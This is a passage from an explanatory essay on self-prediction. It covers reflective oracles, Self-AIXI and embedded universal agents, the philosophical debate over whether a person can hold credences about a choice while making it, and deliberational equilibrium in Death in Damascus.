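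An agent with the oracle can therefore find out its own probabilities without contradiction, but somebody else has to supply the oracle. Approximating it means running more and more programs for longer and longer, which takes far more computation than most agents would need just to act.

### Choosing by asking

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that can reason about a world containing itself. Suppose option 0 would bring the agent $20 and option 1 would bring it $15, and that it values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. Let E be a program that works out the values u₀ and u₁ of the two options and outputs 1 with probability

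(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above one half exactly when option 1 is better. Here it is (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, is told no, and takes option 0. The oracle's answer determines the agent's choice, so the agent doesn't need to predict it beforehand.

In matching pennies, each player's E has to include the other player. This doesn't cause an infinite loop, because the other player only asks the oracle a single question. The result is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In this game, each player plays heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle.

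This second result makes a shared oracle a stronger assumption than it may appear. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle has already fixed one, and every player can consult the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption for separate players, although they suggest that members of a common culture might come close. They think it is more reasonable for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings.

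### Agents who expect to meet their equals

The agents discussed so far know the game and how everyone reasons. An agent that has to learn how others behave starts with a list of possible strategies and a probability for each. If it assigns a positive probability to the others' real strategies, its beliefs contain what the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a grain of truth, and it will learn to predict the others. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium if they know the repeated game they are playing and always choose what looks best.

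When players choose strategies by reasoning from a list of possible strategies, it is hard to make a list that includes the ones they choose. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Under each strategy on the list, a player cooperates until a given round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, the best response is also on the list. But if we add tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may not be on the list. Adding that response changes what the other player should do, so the other player's new best response may be missing too.

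Leike and colleagues solve this by putting on the list everything that a program can do with one reflective oracle. Such a program can also average over the list and find the best response to that average, so the best response is on the list too. An agent can therefore assign positive probability to other agents that reason exactly as it does and that assign positive probability to it. All of them need the same oracle. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, finitely many possible acts and observations, and a computable discount function, which determines how much future rewards count.

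Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, say that it didn't fully state or prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They supply the missing proof.

When the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough for them to learn to play well. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could easily do better. But he started out believing that any other behaviour would very likely end his rewards forever. Winning a third of the time is better than that, so he never tries anything else and never finds out that he was wrong.

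Thompson sampling remedies this. An agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The second player would then sometimes act on a hypothesis that tells him to play tails, and would discover that nothing terrible happens. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players do this over their list of environments, the probability that each is playing close to its best response tends to 1. The agents may still never learn what would have happened in situations they don't reach.

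### AIXI with a model of itself

In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a program could produce, gives more probability to those with shorter programs, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. It has no beliefs about what it will do, because it treats its future actions as decisions it will make when the time comes. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so it isn't part of any environment it considers.

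*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. An AIXI robot would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. A robot that also predicted its own actions could learn from experience that it doesn't do what it plans there, and stay out.

In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that has beliefs about its own strategy as well as about the environment. For each act it could take now, it estimates the reward it would get if it then behaved as it expects to, and it takes the act with the highest estimate. Practical systems do something similar when they train a model to imitate the results of a slow search and then use the model to shorten the next search. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people also plan this way, since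 we make plans without knowing what strategy we will eventually follow.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI would come to act as well as AIXI, but they assumed that its actual strategy was among those it considered possible, without showing how it could be. Wyeth and colleagues show how. If the agent considers every strategy that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle, and chooses its actions with the same oracle, its own strategy is one of them. They prove this first for environments whose probabilities a program can estimate without the oracle, and then for environments that share the oracle with the agent. They leave open another assumption in the original argument, about what the agent believes would happen if it departed from its usual behaviour.

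A case in Wyeth's essay shows why that assumption matters. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown, which it would hate. The best plan is to jump in and swim, and AIXI would do this because it plans the whole sequence. An agent that predicts its later acts may not be sure that it will swim, because it has never jumped in, so it stays on the first island and never learns whether it would have swum.

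An agent's doubt about its own behaviour can keep it out of danger, as with the robot that avoids the radioactive rooms, but it can also make the agent needlessly cautious, as with the swimmer who avoids safe water. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will go on choosing as it does now. He has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it wouldn't normally take, and he doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

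*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) takes another approach to Self-AIXI. Its agent usually takes the act with the highest predicted value, but with a small fixed probability it picks at random from all available acts. The paper proves that the agent's behaviour comes within a small margin of the best possible in the long run, without the assumptions that Catt and colleagues made. The drawback is that the agent never stops taking occasional random acts, which would eventually get the swimmer into the water but might also make the swimmer sink.

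Wyeth's own agent, self-reflective AIXI, predicts its acts and observations as a single sequence. Without an oracle, it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict that sequence, because no program produces its acts. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses it considers include its own behaviour. Self-AIXI instead keeps separate beliefs about itself and the environment, but Wyeth shows that with the oracle, the two agents' beliefs differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts out treating itself as separate from the world can therefore learn that it is part of it, and an agent that starts from the opposite assumption can learn that the separation holds in practice.

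If such an agent read its own source code, it would presumably become almost certain of its next act. To choose, it would still have to estimate what would follow from acts it was almost certain not to take. These estimates always exist, because the method gives every finite sequence of acts and observations a probability above 0, but whether they remain sensible is an open question.

### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

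Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a similar idea for groups of agents that learn about one another. The usual learning methods assume that the environment's rules stay the same, but an environment that contains other learners changes as they learn. To predict them, an agent has to consider what they expect it to do. In their approach, each agent therefore has beliefs about whole universes, which include itself, its surroundings and all the other agents.

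The agent is part of what it predicts, so its own actions can be evidence about others. Two robots running the same software probably behave alike, so if one finds itself cooperating, it has some evidence that the other will too. The framework assigns more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe whose inhabitants resemble one another can be described more briefly because much of the description applies to all of them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's own strategy always carries some information about its environment.

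Meulemans and colleagues first assume that the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and prove that the agents' behaviour then approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does almost the best it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Two identical agents could therefore cooperate where both would defect under standard game theory, because each expects the other to act as it does. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that the agents also approach an equilibrium based on how similar the agents really are.

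They then have to show that agents can have such beliefs. Instead of a reflective oracle, they define a Reflective Universal Inductor, a prediction method whose hypotheses can include universes containing agents that use the same method. They prove that one exists and that its beliefs contain the grain of truth required by the earlier results.

Existing theorems about Bayesian prediction then show that the agent's total prediction error is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the probability it first gave to the actual universe. If w is 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is proportional to 1,000, so even a universe that seemed extremely unlikely at the start causes only finite error. But the agent has to consider every computable universe to get this guarantee. No computer could run such an agent exactly, so it serves as an ideal to compare real systems with.

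## Whether one can predict a choice while making it

Nora is deciding whether to go to the cinema tonight or stay at home. Tom, who has known her for years, thinks there is a 30% chance she will go. She knows her habits at least as well as he does. If she can also think she is 30% likely to go while she is still deciding, she can have an act credence, which is a credence that she will take one of the options she is choosing between.

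Many philosophers think that Nora can't or shouldn't have an act credence. The difficulty is that she is deciding whether to go, and it seems odd to estimate something while deciding it. She faces this difficulty even though, unlike the contrary agent in the previous section, she doesn't want to defy predictions.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), the philosopher Isaac Levi defends a view he had held since the 1980s, that deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it. Rabinowicz opposes this view in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* and distinguishes two versions of it. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she doesn't give them any probability at all.

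Levi thinks even this weak thesis is slightly too strong, because someone choosing among infinitely many equally likely options would have to give each a probability of 0 without ruling any out. His own weak thesis is that Nora must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she is certain of excludes it. She can still be certain that she will do one or the other.

Both theses concern only the choice a person is making now. Levi allows Nora to have a credence about whether she will go to the cinema next Friday. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same restriction in a piece Ramsey wrote in 1929. Ramsey thought someone can treat her future conduct as "an intellectual problem" by asking whether she will be able to keep something up. A present choice isn't such a problem, because she can make either answer true.

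### Betting on one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that Ramsey's method of measuring credences by bets fails when Nora is betting on something she is now choosing.

Suppose an agent values an evening at home $4 more than an evening at the cinema, leaving aside any bets. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she goes to the cinema. If she takes the bet and goes, she gains $5 on the bet and loses $4 on the evening, so she should do both. If the bet instead costs $4 and pays $6, she can gain only $2 on it, so she should refuse it and stay at home.

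Each bet costs two thirds of its prize. If her willingness to bet reflected a credence, she would accept both bets when that credence was above two thirds and refuse both when it was below. But she accepts one and refuses the other, because her answer depends only on whether she can win more than $4. The bets therefore measure how much she prefers to stay at home.

Levi considers a bet on the option she prefers. Suppose a ticket costs $9.99 and pays $10 if she stays at home. She now has four options. If we count the evening at home as worth $4 and the cinema as worth nothing, they have these values:

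| | Stay at home | Go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | $4.01 | −$9.99 |
| Don't buy it | $4.00 | $0 |

Buying the ticket and staying at home is the best option, and it remains at least as good as any other at every price up to $10. Her fair price for a ticket that pays $10 is therefore $10. If that price measured her credence, she would be certain that she will stay at home. Going to the cinema would then no longer be an option for her, by Levi's weak thesis.

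The same reasoning applies to every choice. If a person's credences about her acts match her betting prices, she is certain that she will choose rationally, so only rational acts are open to her. Rules of rational choice would then never exclude anything she could do. Levi thinks such rules must sometimes exclude an available option, so he concludes that she shouldn't assign probabilities to her options.

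Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that Nora would accept the package of buying the ticket and staying at home. She may still be unwilling to buy the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt that she would stay at home after paying $10, the ticket is a bad buy, because the most she can get back is $10. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow lorry who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but wouldn't accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes.

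Levi replies that if she controls both parts, she can choose them together, and there is no room for doubt about whether she will carry them out. If she does doubt it, she is predicting what she will do that evening, not deciding it, and he has no objection to credences in that case.

This reply justifies the price of $10, but it also makes the price a poor measure of belief. Whatever she expected before the offer, Nora would pay $10 because she prefers to stay at home and can do so. Rabinowicz accepts that she has no betting rate for her present options. He concludes that credences and betting rates can differ, especially when the offer of a bet changes the probability of the event. Nora could therefore still have had a credence before the offer, even though the bet is a poor way to measure it.

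Bets on future acts raise a similar problem, since a large enough bet on going to the cinema next Friday would give Nora a reason to go. Rabinowicz suggests imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it. That works for the choice on Friday, but not for a choice she makes at the same time as the bet, because she has no time to forget it.

He therefore describes another arrangement for present choices. Nora agrees to trade, at a fixed price, a ticket that pays $1 if she goes to the cinema. When she agrees, she doesn't know whether she will have to buy or sell it. If her credence that she will go is 0.3 and the price is 30 cents, she expects to break even either way. At 40 cents she would expect to lose 10 cents by buying, and at 20 cents she would expect to lose 10 cents by selling. If she judges the arrangement by the worse of the two expected results, she will accept it only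 at 30 cents. The agreement also gives her no motive to go or to stay away, because she doesn't know which would pay.

Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant of which side of a bet they will get. The method also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under such ignorance, and under Levi's own rule Nora would refuse even at 30 cents. So the arrangement shows that an act credence could affect someone's willingness to bet, but it isn't a practical way to measure that credence.

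### Whether an act credence has any use

Spohn also has a simpler argument, which he thinks explains why the strong thesis is so appealing. A person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. If the probabilities of her acts play no part in her decision, there is no point in supposing that she has them.

Levi agrees, and calls such credences "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, meaning a by-product that contributes nothing to it. Rabinowicz had taken Levi and Spohn to hold that act credences are incoherent, but Levi replies that neither claims this without further assumptions. His own argument assumes that credences fix a person's betting rates and the expected values of her options, and that rules of choice sometimes exclude an available option. Someone could reject these assumptions without contradicting herself. Nora may therefore think, while choosing, that she is 30%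 likely to go, as long as she doesn't use the 30% to work out what her options are worth.

This correction leaves much less to disagree about. Rabinowicz first replies that a useless credence may still be harmless. Suppose Nora had a credence of 30% yesterday that she would go out, because she goes out on about three evenings in ten. When she starts deliberating, she still remembers those evenings and has learned nothing that makes them less relevant. Rabinowicz sees no reason to confine the credence to a part of her mind that the part making the choice can't access, unless the credence does some damage.

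He also thinks act credences can be useful. If an option looks unattractive and Nora thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she can save time by not considering it in detail. Her credences may also change as she leans one way and then the other, and in some cases these changes affect what she should do, as the next section explains. Spohn answered that these uses belong to the process of deliberating, whereas decision theory is about which choice is rational. That is a reasonable defence of leaving act credences out of decision theory, but not of the claim that a deliberating person has none.

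The strong thesis also excludes more than credences about acts. Suppose Nora thinks that Tom is 90% likely to see the film if she goes and 40% likely to see it if she doesn't. If she also has a credence of 55% that he will see it, we can calculate her credence that she will go:

P(she goes) = (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.3.

If she can't have a credence about going, she can't have one about Tom seeing the film either, as long as she has a credence that he will see it given that she goes and another given that she doesn't. Spohn and Levi accept that their thesis extends to everything whose probability depends on her choice.

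### Credences that disappear during deliberation

Alan Hájek (*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, 2016) thinks such gaps would cause trouble throughout the Bayesian theory of belief, including its rules for conditional probability and for learning from evidence. If the strong thesis were true, these gaps would appear whenever someone deliberated rationally. He rejects the thesis and suggests several roles that act credences could play.

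*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) discusses several of his examples. In one, a man thinks in the afternoon that there is a 50% chance he will choose red wine with dinner. According to the strong thesis, his credence disappears when he begins to deliberate at seven, and he has one again once he has decided. Neither change follows the usual Bayesian rule for learning. The afternoon credence also conflicts with Reflection, which requires it to equal his expectation of his credence at seven, when he won't have one.

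Hájek also imagines an observer who knows a lot about an unnamed person's situation and has credences about what that person will choose. The observer then discovers that he is that person. It would be strange if this discovery made him lose those credences, especially since people usually have more evidence about their own choices than onlookers do.

Liu and Price reply that gaps of this kind are common because thinking takes time. Miss Marple, the detective, was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and now she is walking round the garden working out what it means. Saying that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and nobody yet knows what figure would be right. Similarly, an airport arrivals board shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning. If Marple knew before lunch that she would spend the afternoon like this, a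 literal reading of Reflection implies that she had no credence even then.

The comparison makes the gaps less alarming, but it doesn't show that every deliberating person has one, because Marple has new evidence and Nora may have none. Liu and Price also allow that Marple's old 75% could stay in her memory until she replaces it. Nora could keep her 30% the same way, or carry a phone that constantly updates a forecast of what she will do. Liu and Price think that whether we call either of these figures her credence is partly a matter of terminology.

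They describe two simple robots to show that an agent's ability to predict a choice while making it depends on how the agent works. Both robots move left or right according to a random toss. One tosses a coin inside its body and can meanwhile calculate that it is 50% likely to move left. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its whole processor and tosses that. It can't estimate anything during the toss because it needs the processor to make estimates. If choosing takes up all of a person's attention, people are like the second robot, but that would be a fact about human psychology, not a law of rational choice.

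### Looking through the question

Liu and Price think there is also a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks Nora whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she tries to remember her state of mind. But if someone asks whether she believes it is raining now, she looks out of the window. Moran calls this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to the weather itself.

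Moran extends the idea to action. When Nora asks herself what she is going to do tonight, she thinks about the film, the weather and how tired she is. She doesn't normally count how often she has gone out on similar evenings. Once she has an answer, she knows what she will do and can tell Tom. But she knows it by deciding, while Tom would have to rely on evidence.

Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest in a boarding house. The owner asks him each morning whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question with an order and the second with a forecast. His forecasts are always wrong, so one morning she asks sarcastically whether he wants toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today. While he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first, because he can answer both by making up his mind.

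On their proposal, an agent can't form a credence about her act from evidence while deciding on it. She can still have a stored record of an earlier credence, a forecast on her phone, or a credence that results from her own tentative decision. Transparency would also explain why Nora can lack a credence that Tom has, even though she knows more about herself than he does.

The argument depends on what counts as an agent. Moran holds that an agent takes responsibility for the answers it reaches by deliberating, and on that view Nora's phone is no more part of her than Tom is. Liu and Price accept that counting Nora and her phone as one agent gives a different result.

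Even on Moran's view, Nora may not have to stay with one way of answering. She could stop thinking about the film, consider how often she has gone out before, and then go back to deciding. The philosopher Howard Sobel, whom Rabinowicz quotes, remarks that if someone interrupted us to ask what we were likely to do, we might find that we already had an opinion. It would be odd to insist that the opinion formed only then. Transparency shows that Nora can't settle her choice by looking up her record, but it doesn't follow that she can't have a credence based on that record.

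### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce, who defended the accuracy argument against Caie, rejected Levi's thesis in 2002. As Liu and Price explain, he agrees that an act credence can't justify an act. In his view, it is always a fallacy to reason "I'm likely to stay at home, so I should." Nora might stay at home to prove yesterday's prediction right, but then her reason is that she made the prediction.

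Joyce nevertheless thinks an agent must have beliefs about its own acts. To see going to the cinema as up to her, Nora must be certain that if she decides to go, she will go. He also thinks she needs beliefs about what she will decide, because these help cause what she does. As staying at home comes to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide to stay, and when she is certain of it, she has made up her mind.

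Becoming more confident of something because it looks attractive is normally wishful thinking. Joyce answers this worry with David Velleman's view that beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. If Nora's confidence that she will decide to stay leads her to decide to stay, then having the belief gives her evidence for it. The same would be true if she were confident that she would decide to go. Velleman says she has "epistemic freedom" in such a case, because she may believe either and will be right.

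Certainty that she will go to the film and certainty that she will stay home are both fixed points of Nora's influence function. Bob, whose chance of clearing a chasm equalled his confidence that he would, also had more than one fixed point, but his evidence gave him no reason to prefer any of them. Nora can choose between hers by comparing the film with an evening at home. Her belief can track what she does because that comparison produces both.

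Joyce later concluded that a person who regards herself as free needn't match her beliefs about her present acts to the evidence she already has about them. Liu and Price think this brings him very close to Levi, who denies only that she can predict her choice from such evidence. Joyce describes an intention as partly a belief, while Ramsey kept the two apart and allowed her to form a belief only once she had an intention. According to Liu and Price, much of the dispute is about which states to call beliefs.

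Liu and Price also notice that self-fulfilment can't be the whole explanation. A coin with "The result is heads" written on its heads side and "The result is tails" on its tails side always lands with a true sentence face up, but that doesn't entitle anyone to ignore evidence that the coin is biased. Joyce therefore needs a further reason why Nora may ignore her record, and Liu and Price think transparency provides it. Without such a reason, she could know that either belief would come true and still have good evidence about which one she will end up with.

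### Being certain and still having to decide

In Anscombe's example, a shopper who has decided to buy eggs can say that he is going to buy them. His decision entitles him to say so, and he doesn't need to watch himself to find out what will be in his basket. Philosophers call this practical knowledge. If there is such knowledge, a person can know a fact about the future without inferring it from evidence.

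In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons a person uses. Someone may predict that she will lose a match or decide to lose it on purpose, and either way she expects to lose. But she predicts it on evidence, such as her opponent being better, and decides it because she sees something in favour of losing. Hieronymi thinks that people may rely on their decisions by default, without checking how often they carry them out, until something shows that they can't.

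Hieronymi disagrees with those who conclude that a person must ignore her predictions when she decides, or at least can't be certain of a choice while making it. Suppose a woman is considering whether to adopt a child, and her best friend is confident that she will. The woman trusts her friend's judgement, so she becomes certain too. She still hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to forget the prediction, and if anything she will be impressed by how well her friend knows her.

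It matters in this example that her certainty comes from her friend's testimony. If she had predicted her choice by going over the reasons herself, an opponent could say that she had already decided and that her certainty came from the decision.

Hieronymi argues that the woman still has something to decide, because an outcome can be certain and still depend on a decision. The woman is certain that she will adopt, but only because she is certain that she will decide to. If she dropped the question and waited to see what happened, she would be misunderstanding why the prediction is true. Hieronymi contrasts the adoption with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. It would be pointless for the patient to decide about the outcome, even though she is uncertain what it will be.

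This conflicts with Levi's weak thesis, because he would say that not adopting is no longer one of the woman's options. Levi and Hieronymi disagree about what makes something an option. Levi requires it to be consistent with everything the agent is certain of, while Hieronymi requires only that the outcome depend on the agent's decision. Hieronymi's account fits ordinary speech better, since we would still say that the woman has a decision to make. But if the woman is certain that she will adopt, it is hard to see what she is comparing when she weighs adopting against not adopting. Hieronymi says that the woman needn't seriously imagine the other future, just as someone can settle whether two times two is four without imagining that it isn't.

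### Expecting to break a resolution

In Hieronymi's example, what the woman expects to do happens to be what she will think best. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that Hájek makes prediction look too harmless by considering easy choices, such as which wine to order. She takes a harder case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which a woman is thinking of running a marathon. This would require months of training, and the woman has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise.

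If someone making a difficult resolution believes that she will keep it, she seems to believe against her evidence. If she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can make it sincerely. She could avoid both problems by never making difficult resolutions, but she would have to give up a great deal, including marriage vows and attempts to stop smoking. Vavova adds the case of a woman considering a career in philosophy who knows that women hold only about 17% of full-time jobs in the field. Her teachers don't want to mislead her about her prospects, but they don't want the statistics to settle her decision.

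Vavova compares the marathon with one that chooses its runners by lottery. Suppose another woman is sure to do the training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both women, but the first can decide to keep training, while the second can't decide to win the lottery. If the first woman treats her 30% chance like the odds in a lottery, she is mistaken about what is up to her and may cause her own failure.

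Vavova thinks deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out, so a person can have credences about her own acts but should use them differently when she is deciding. This doesn't mean she should ignore her record, since a smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try to do so in a stressful month with nobody to help him.

Vavova suggests two ways to make this more precise. The runner might accept that her objective chance of success is 30% and still have a higher credence, because success is up to her. Vavova admits that this would violate the Principal Principle. Alternatively, the 30% might be weaker evidence in the runner's case than in the lottery, so she should be less sure of the figure. Neither suggestion is fully convincing, because the resolutions the runner broke in the past were also up to her, so her record of success already reflects her freedom to succeed.

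Marušić's solution is that she should treat her record as evidence of how difficult the training will be, and plan accordingly. Hieronymi agrees but thinks the record can also support a prediction. Her example is Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but expects that he won't. Writing it may not be especially hard, but he can't rely on himself to choose to do it when the time comes.

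Procrastinate could bet a colleague that he will finish on time, which would give him a new reason to write and make his prediction out of date. The runner could do something similar by arranging to train with a friend, since her 30% comes from resolutions she tried to keep alone. If nothing like this will work, Procrastinate should decline the review so that the editor can ask someone else. Either way, he uses the forecast to prevent the failure or reduce the harm.

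People can also use a prediction about themselves as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses Stephen White's example of Pierre, who knows an embarrassing secret about a friend and expects to reveal it eventually. If he tells it now to impress some popular people, on the grounds that he would have told it anyway, he is using his own weakness to get something he should have gone without. If he tells it now in company where it will do little damage, because he would otherwise blurt it out where it would do much more, his reasoning is acceptable. He makes the same prediction in both cases, but a loyal friend could share only the second reason for acting on it.

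Sartre described a further mistake, which he called bad faith, in which someone pretends that the prediction has left him nothing to decide. The smoker who says "I know I'll have one by Friday" may be doing this. His forecast may be well supported, but on Friday he will still have to decide whether to light the cigarette.

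## Decision theories that use predictions of one's own acts

Spohn wanted to leave act credences out of decision theory, because a person takes the option she likes best however likely she thinks she is to take it. In some decisions, though, the option she likes best depends on the one she expects to take. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. Nora is in Damascus and can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city she will choose and is waiting there. He is never wrong, but he isn't watching her, so nothing she does now will change where he is.

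Suppose that survival is worth 1 to her, death is worth 0, and the journey costs 0.1:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 0 |

Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo, assuming, against Levi, that she can have one while she is choosing. Since Death is always right, p is also her credence that he is in Aleppo. In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it would bring about, so she keeps p fixed while she compares the two cities. Aleppo is worth 0.9(1 − p) − 0.1p, which comes to 0.9 − p, and Damascus is worth p. As soon as she settles on one city, she has reason to prefer the other. If she is sure she will go to Aleppo, going is worth −0.1 and staying in Damascus is worth 1. If she is sure she will stay, staying is worth 0 and going is worth 0.9.

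### Deliberating until nothing changes

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, thinks a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. Nora can foresee this, and he blames causal decision theory. His remedy, taken largely from Brian Skyrms, is to have her make up her mind gradually. When one city looks better, she slightly raises her credence that she will go there, works out the values again, and repeats this until nothing changes.

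Suppose that at each step she changes p by a quarter of the amount by which Aleppo is worth more than Damascus. If she starts at 0.2, Aleppo is worth 0.7 and Damascus 0.2, so p rises to 0.325. The next two values are about 0.388 and 0.419, and p approaches 0.45, where both cities are worth 0.45. If she starts at 0.9, p falls towards 0.45 in the same way. If she instead started at 0.2 and changed p by the whole difference, p would alternate between 0.2 and 0.7 forever, much as the radio station's traffic forecasts did.

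A credence that this process leaves unchanged is a deliberational equilibrium. Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and the rule for revising credences is continuous. He thinks an ideally rational person would already be in equilibrium and wouldn't have to go through the process, which only helps us see that an equilibrium exists.

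In an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values a world without psychopaths at 10 and his own death at −100. He starts out only 1% confident that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and not pressing is worth 0. But he thinks that anyone who presses the button is 90% likely to be a psychopath, so once he is sure he will press it, pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. He reaches equilibrium, where pressing and not pressing are worth the same, when he is about 10% confident that he will press the button and 9% confident that he is a psychopath.

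Egan offered such cases as counterexamples to causal decision theory, since many people feel that Johnny clearly shouldn't press. The equilibrium doesn't fully support this intuition, because at equilibrium pressing and not pressing are equally good. Bales (2020) defends the theory differently in *Intentions and instability*, arguing that Egan's objection fails if a person's options are intentions rather than outward acts.

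Deliberational equilibrium also connects decision theory with game theory. Apart from the fare, Death in Damascus is matching pennies with Death as the opponent. Skyrms showed that the equilibria of players' deliberations are exactly the Nash equilibria of their game if all the players begin with the same credences about one another, treat their acts as independent, and know how everyone revises. Arntzenius calls these assumptions strong.

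### What to do at 0.45

Nora still has to be in one city or the other tomorrow. Arntzenius's theory doesn't tell her which, because he thinks decision theory evaluates a person's credences at the end of her deliberation, not her acts. He admits that this is odd. The natural alternative is to read 0.45 as an instruction to go to Aleppo with 45% probability. But people rarely have a device that chooses for them at whatever odds they set, and having one would change the problem. If Nora could toss a fair coin that Death couldn't predict, she would have an even chance of surviving wherever he was.

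Nora's equilibrium credence of 0.45 that she will go to Aleppo may not be accurate. Suppose she always breaks ties by taking the option that comes first in the alphabet. At equilibrium she will certainly go to Aleppo, although she gives this a probability of only 45%. If she knew about her habit, her credence would rise to 1 and she would no longer be in equilibrium. A deliberational equilibrium requires only that neither option look better than the other, so it need not be a fixed point of her influence function, where she goes to Aleppo with the probability she expects.

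James Joyce published a similar account in 2012, in which both cities look equally good to Nora once she reaches equilibrium, so she may pick either. This lets her choose, but if she notices which city she has picked, the other will look better again. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively prefers Joyce's account. He argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities.

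Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and thinks it should cover as many cases as possible, including those in which no option is ratifiable. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who is sure she will take it. In his example, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure of what they will do. Ignoring the fare, Nora has a 40% chance of surviving if she makes up her mind to go to either city, but no chance if her deliberation settles at the equilibrium of 0.5.

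Arntzenius partly answers this by excluding observers who respond abruptly to a person's credences, on the grounds that physical processes are continuous. But suppose the sister's attack became steadily more likely as Nora's credence approached 0.5, and was certain only there. Nora's equilibrium would still be 0.5, because the threat reduces the value of both cities in the same proportion. The method considers only what her acts would cause, so it leaves out the effects of her credences.

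Another answer is that Nora should stay at home and save the fare. In evidential decision theory, the value of an act is the value one would expect on learning that one had done it. Nora expects to die wherever she goes, so Aleppo is worth −0.1 and Damascus is worth 0. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, propose functional decision theory, which gives the same advice for a different reason. Under this theory, an agent considers which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, rather than which physical act would. If Death predicted Nora's choice by working out her procedure's output, he would be waiting in whichever city it selected, and only the fare would differ.

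Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, would call this reasoning fatalistic. Nora can't change how confident she is of meeting Death, but that doesn't mean she can't avoid him. Someone who knew that Death was in Aleppo and saw her setting off for Aleppo would want her to turn back, because she would be safe in Damascus. Gallow still thinks causal decision theory is flawed because its advice changes with Nora's predictions about what she will do, and a rationally permitted choice shouldn't stop being permitted as soon as someone makes it. The onlooker is right that Nora would be safe if she turned back. But if she were the sort of person who turns back, Death would have foreseen that too, so the onlooker's advice can help only someone whose choice Death has predicted wrongly.

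### Better and worse equilibria

Gallow also considers Cake in Damascus, in which a fairy godmother has left cake in the city where she predicted Nora would be. Suppose the cake is worth 1, the fare is still 0.1, and p is Nora's credence that she will go to Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth p − 0.1 and Damascus is worth 1 − p. They are equal at p = 0.55, but this equilibrium is unstable. If Nora starts above it, deliberation will make her certain of going to Aleppo, and if she starts below it, certain of staying in Damascus. If the prediction is correct, she gets 0.9 in Aleppo and 1 in Damascus, so starting 60% confident that she will travel leads her to buy a ticket and get the smaller amount.

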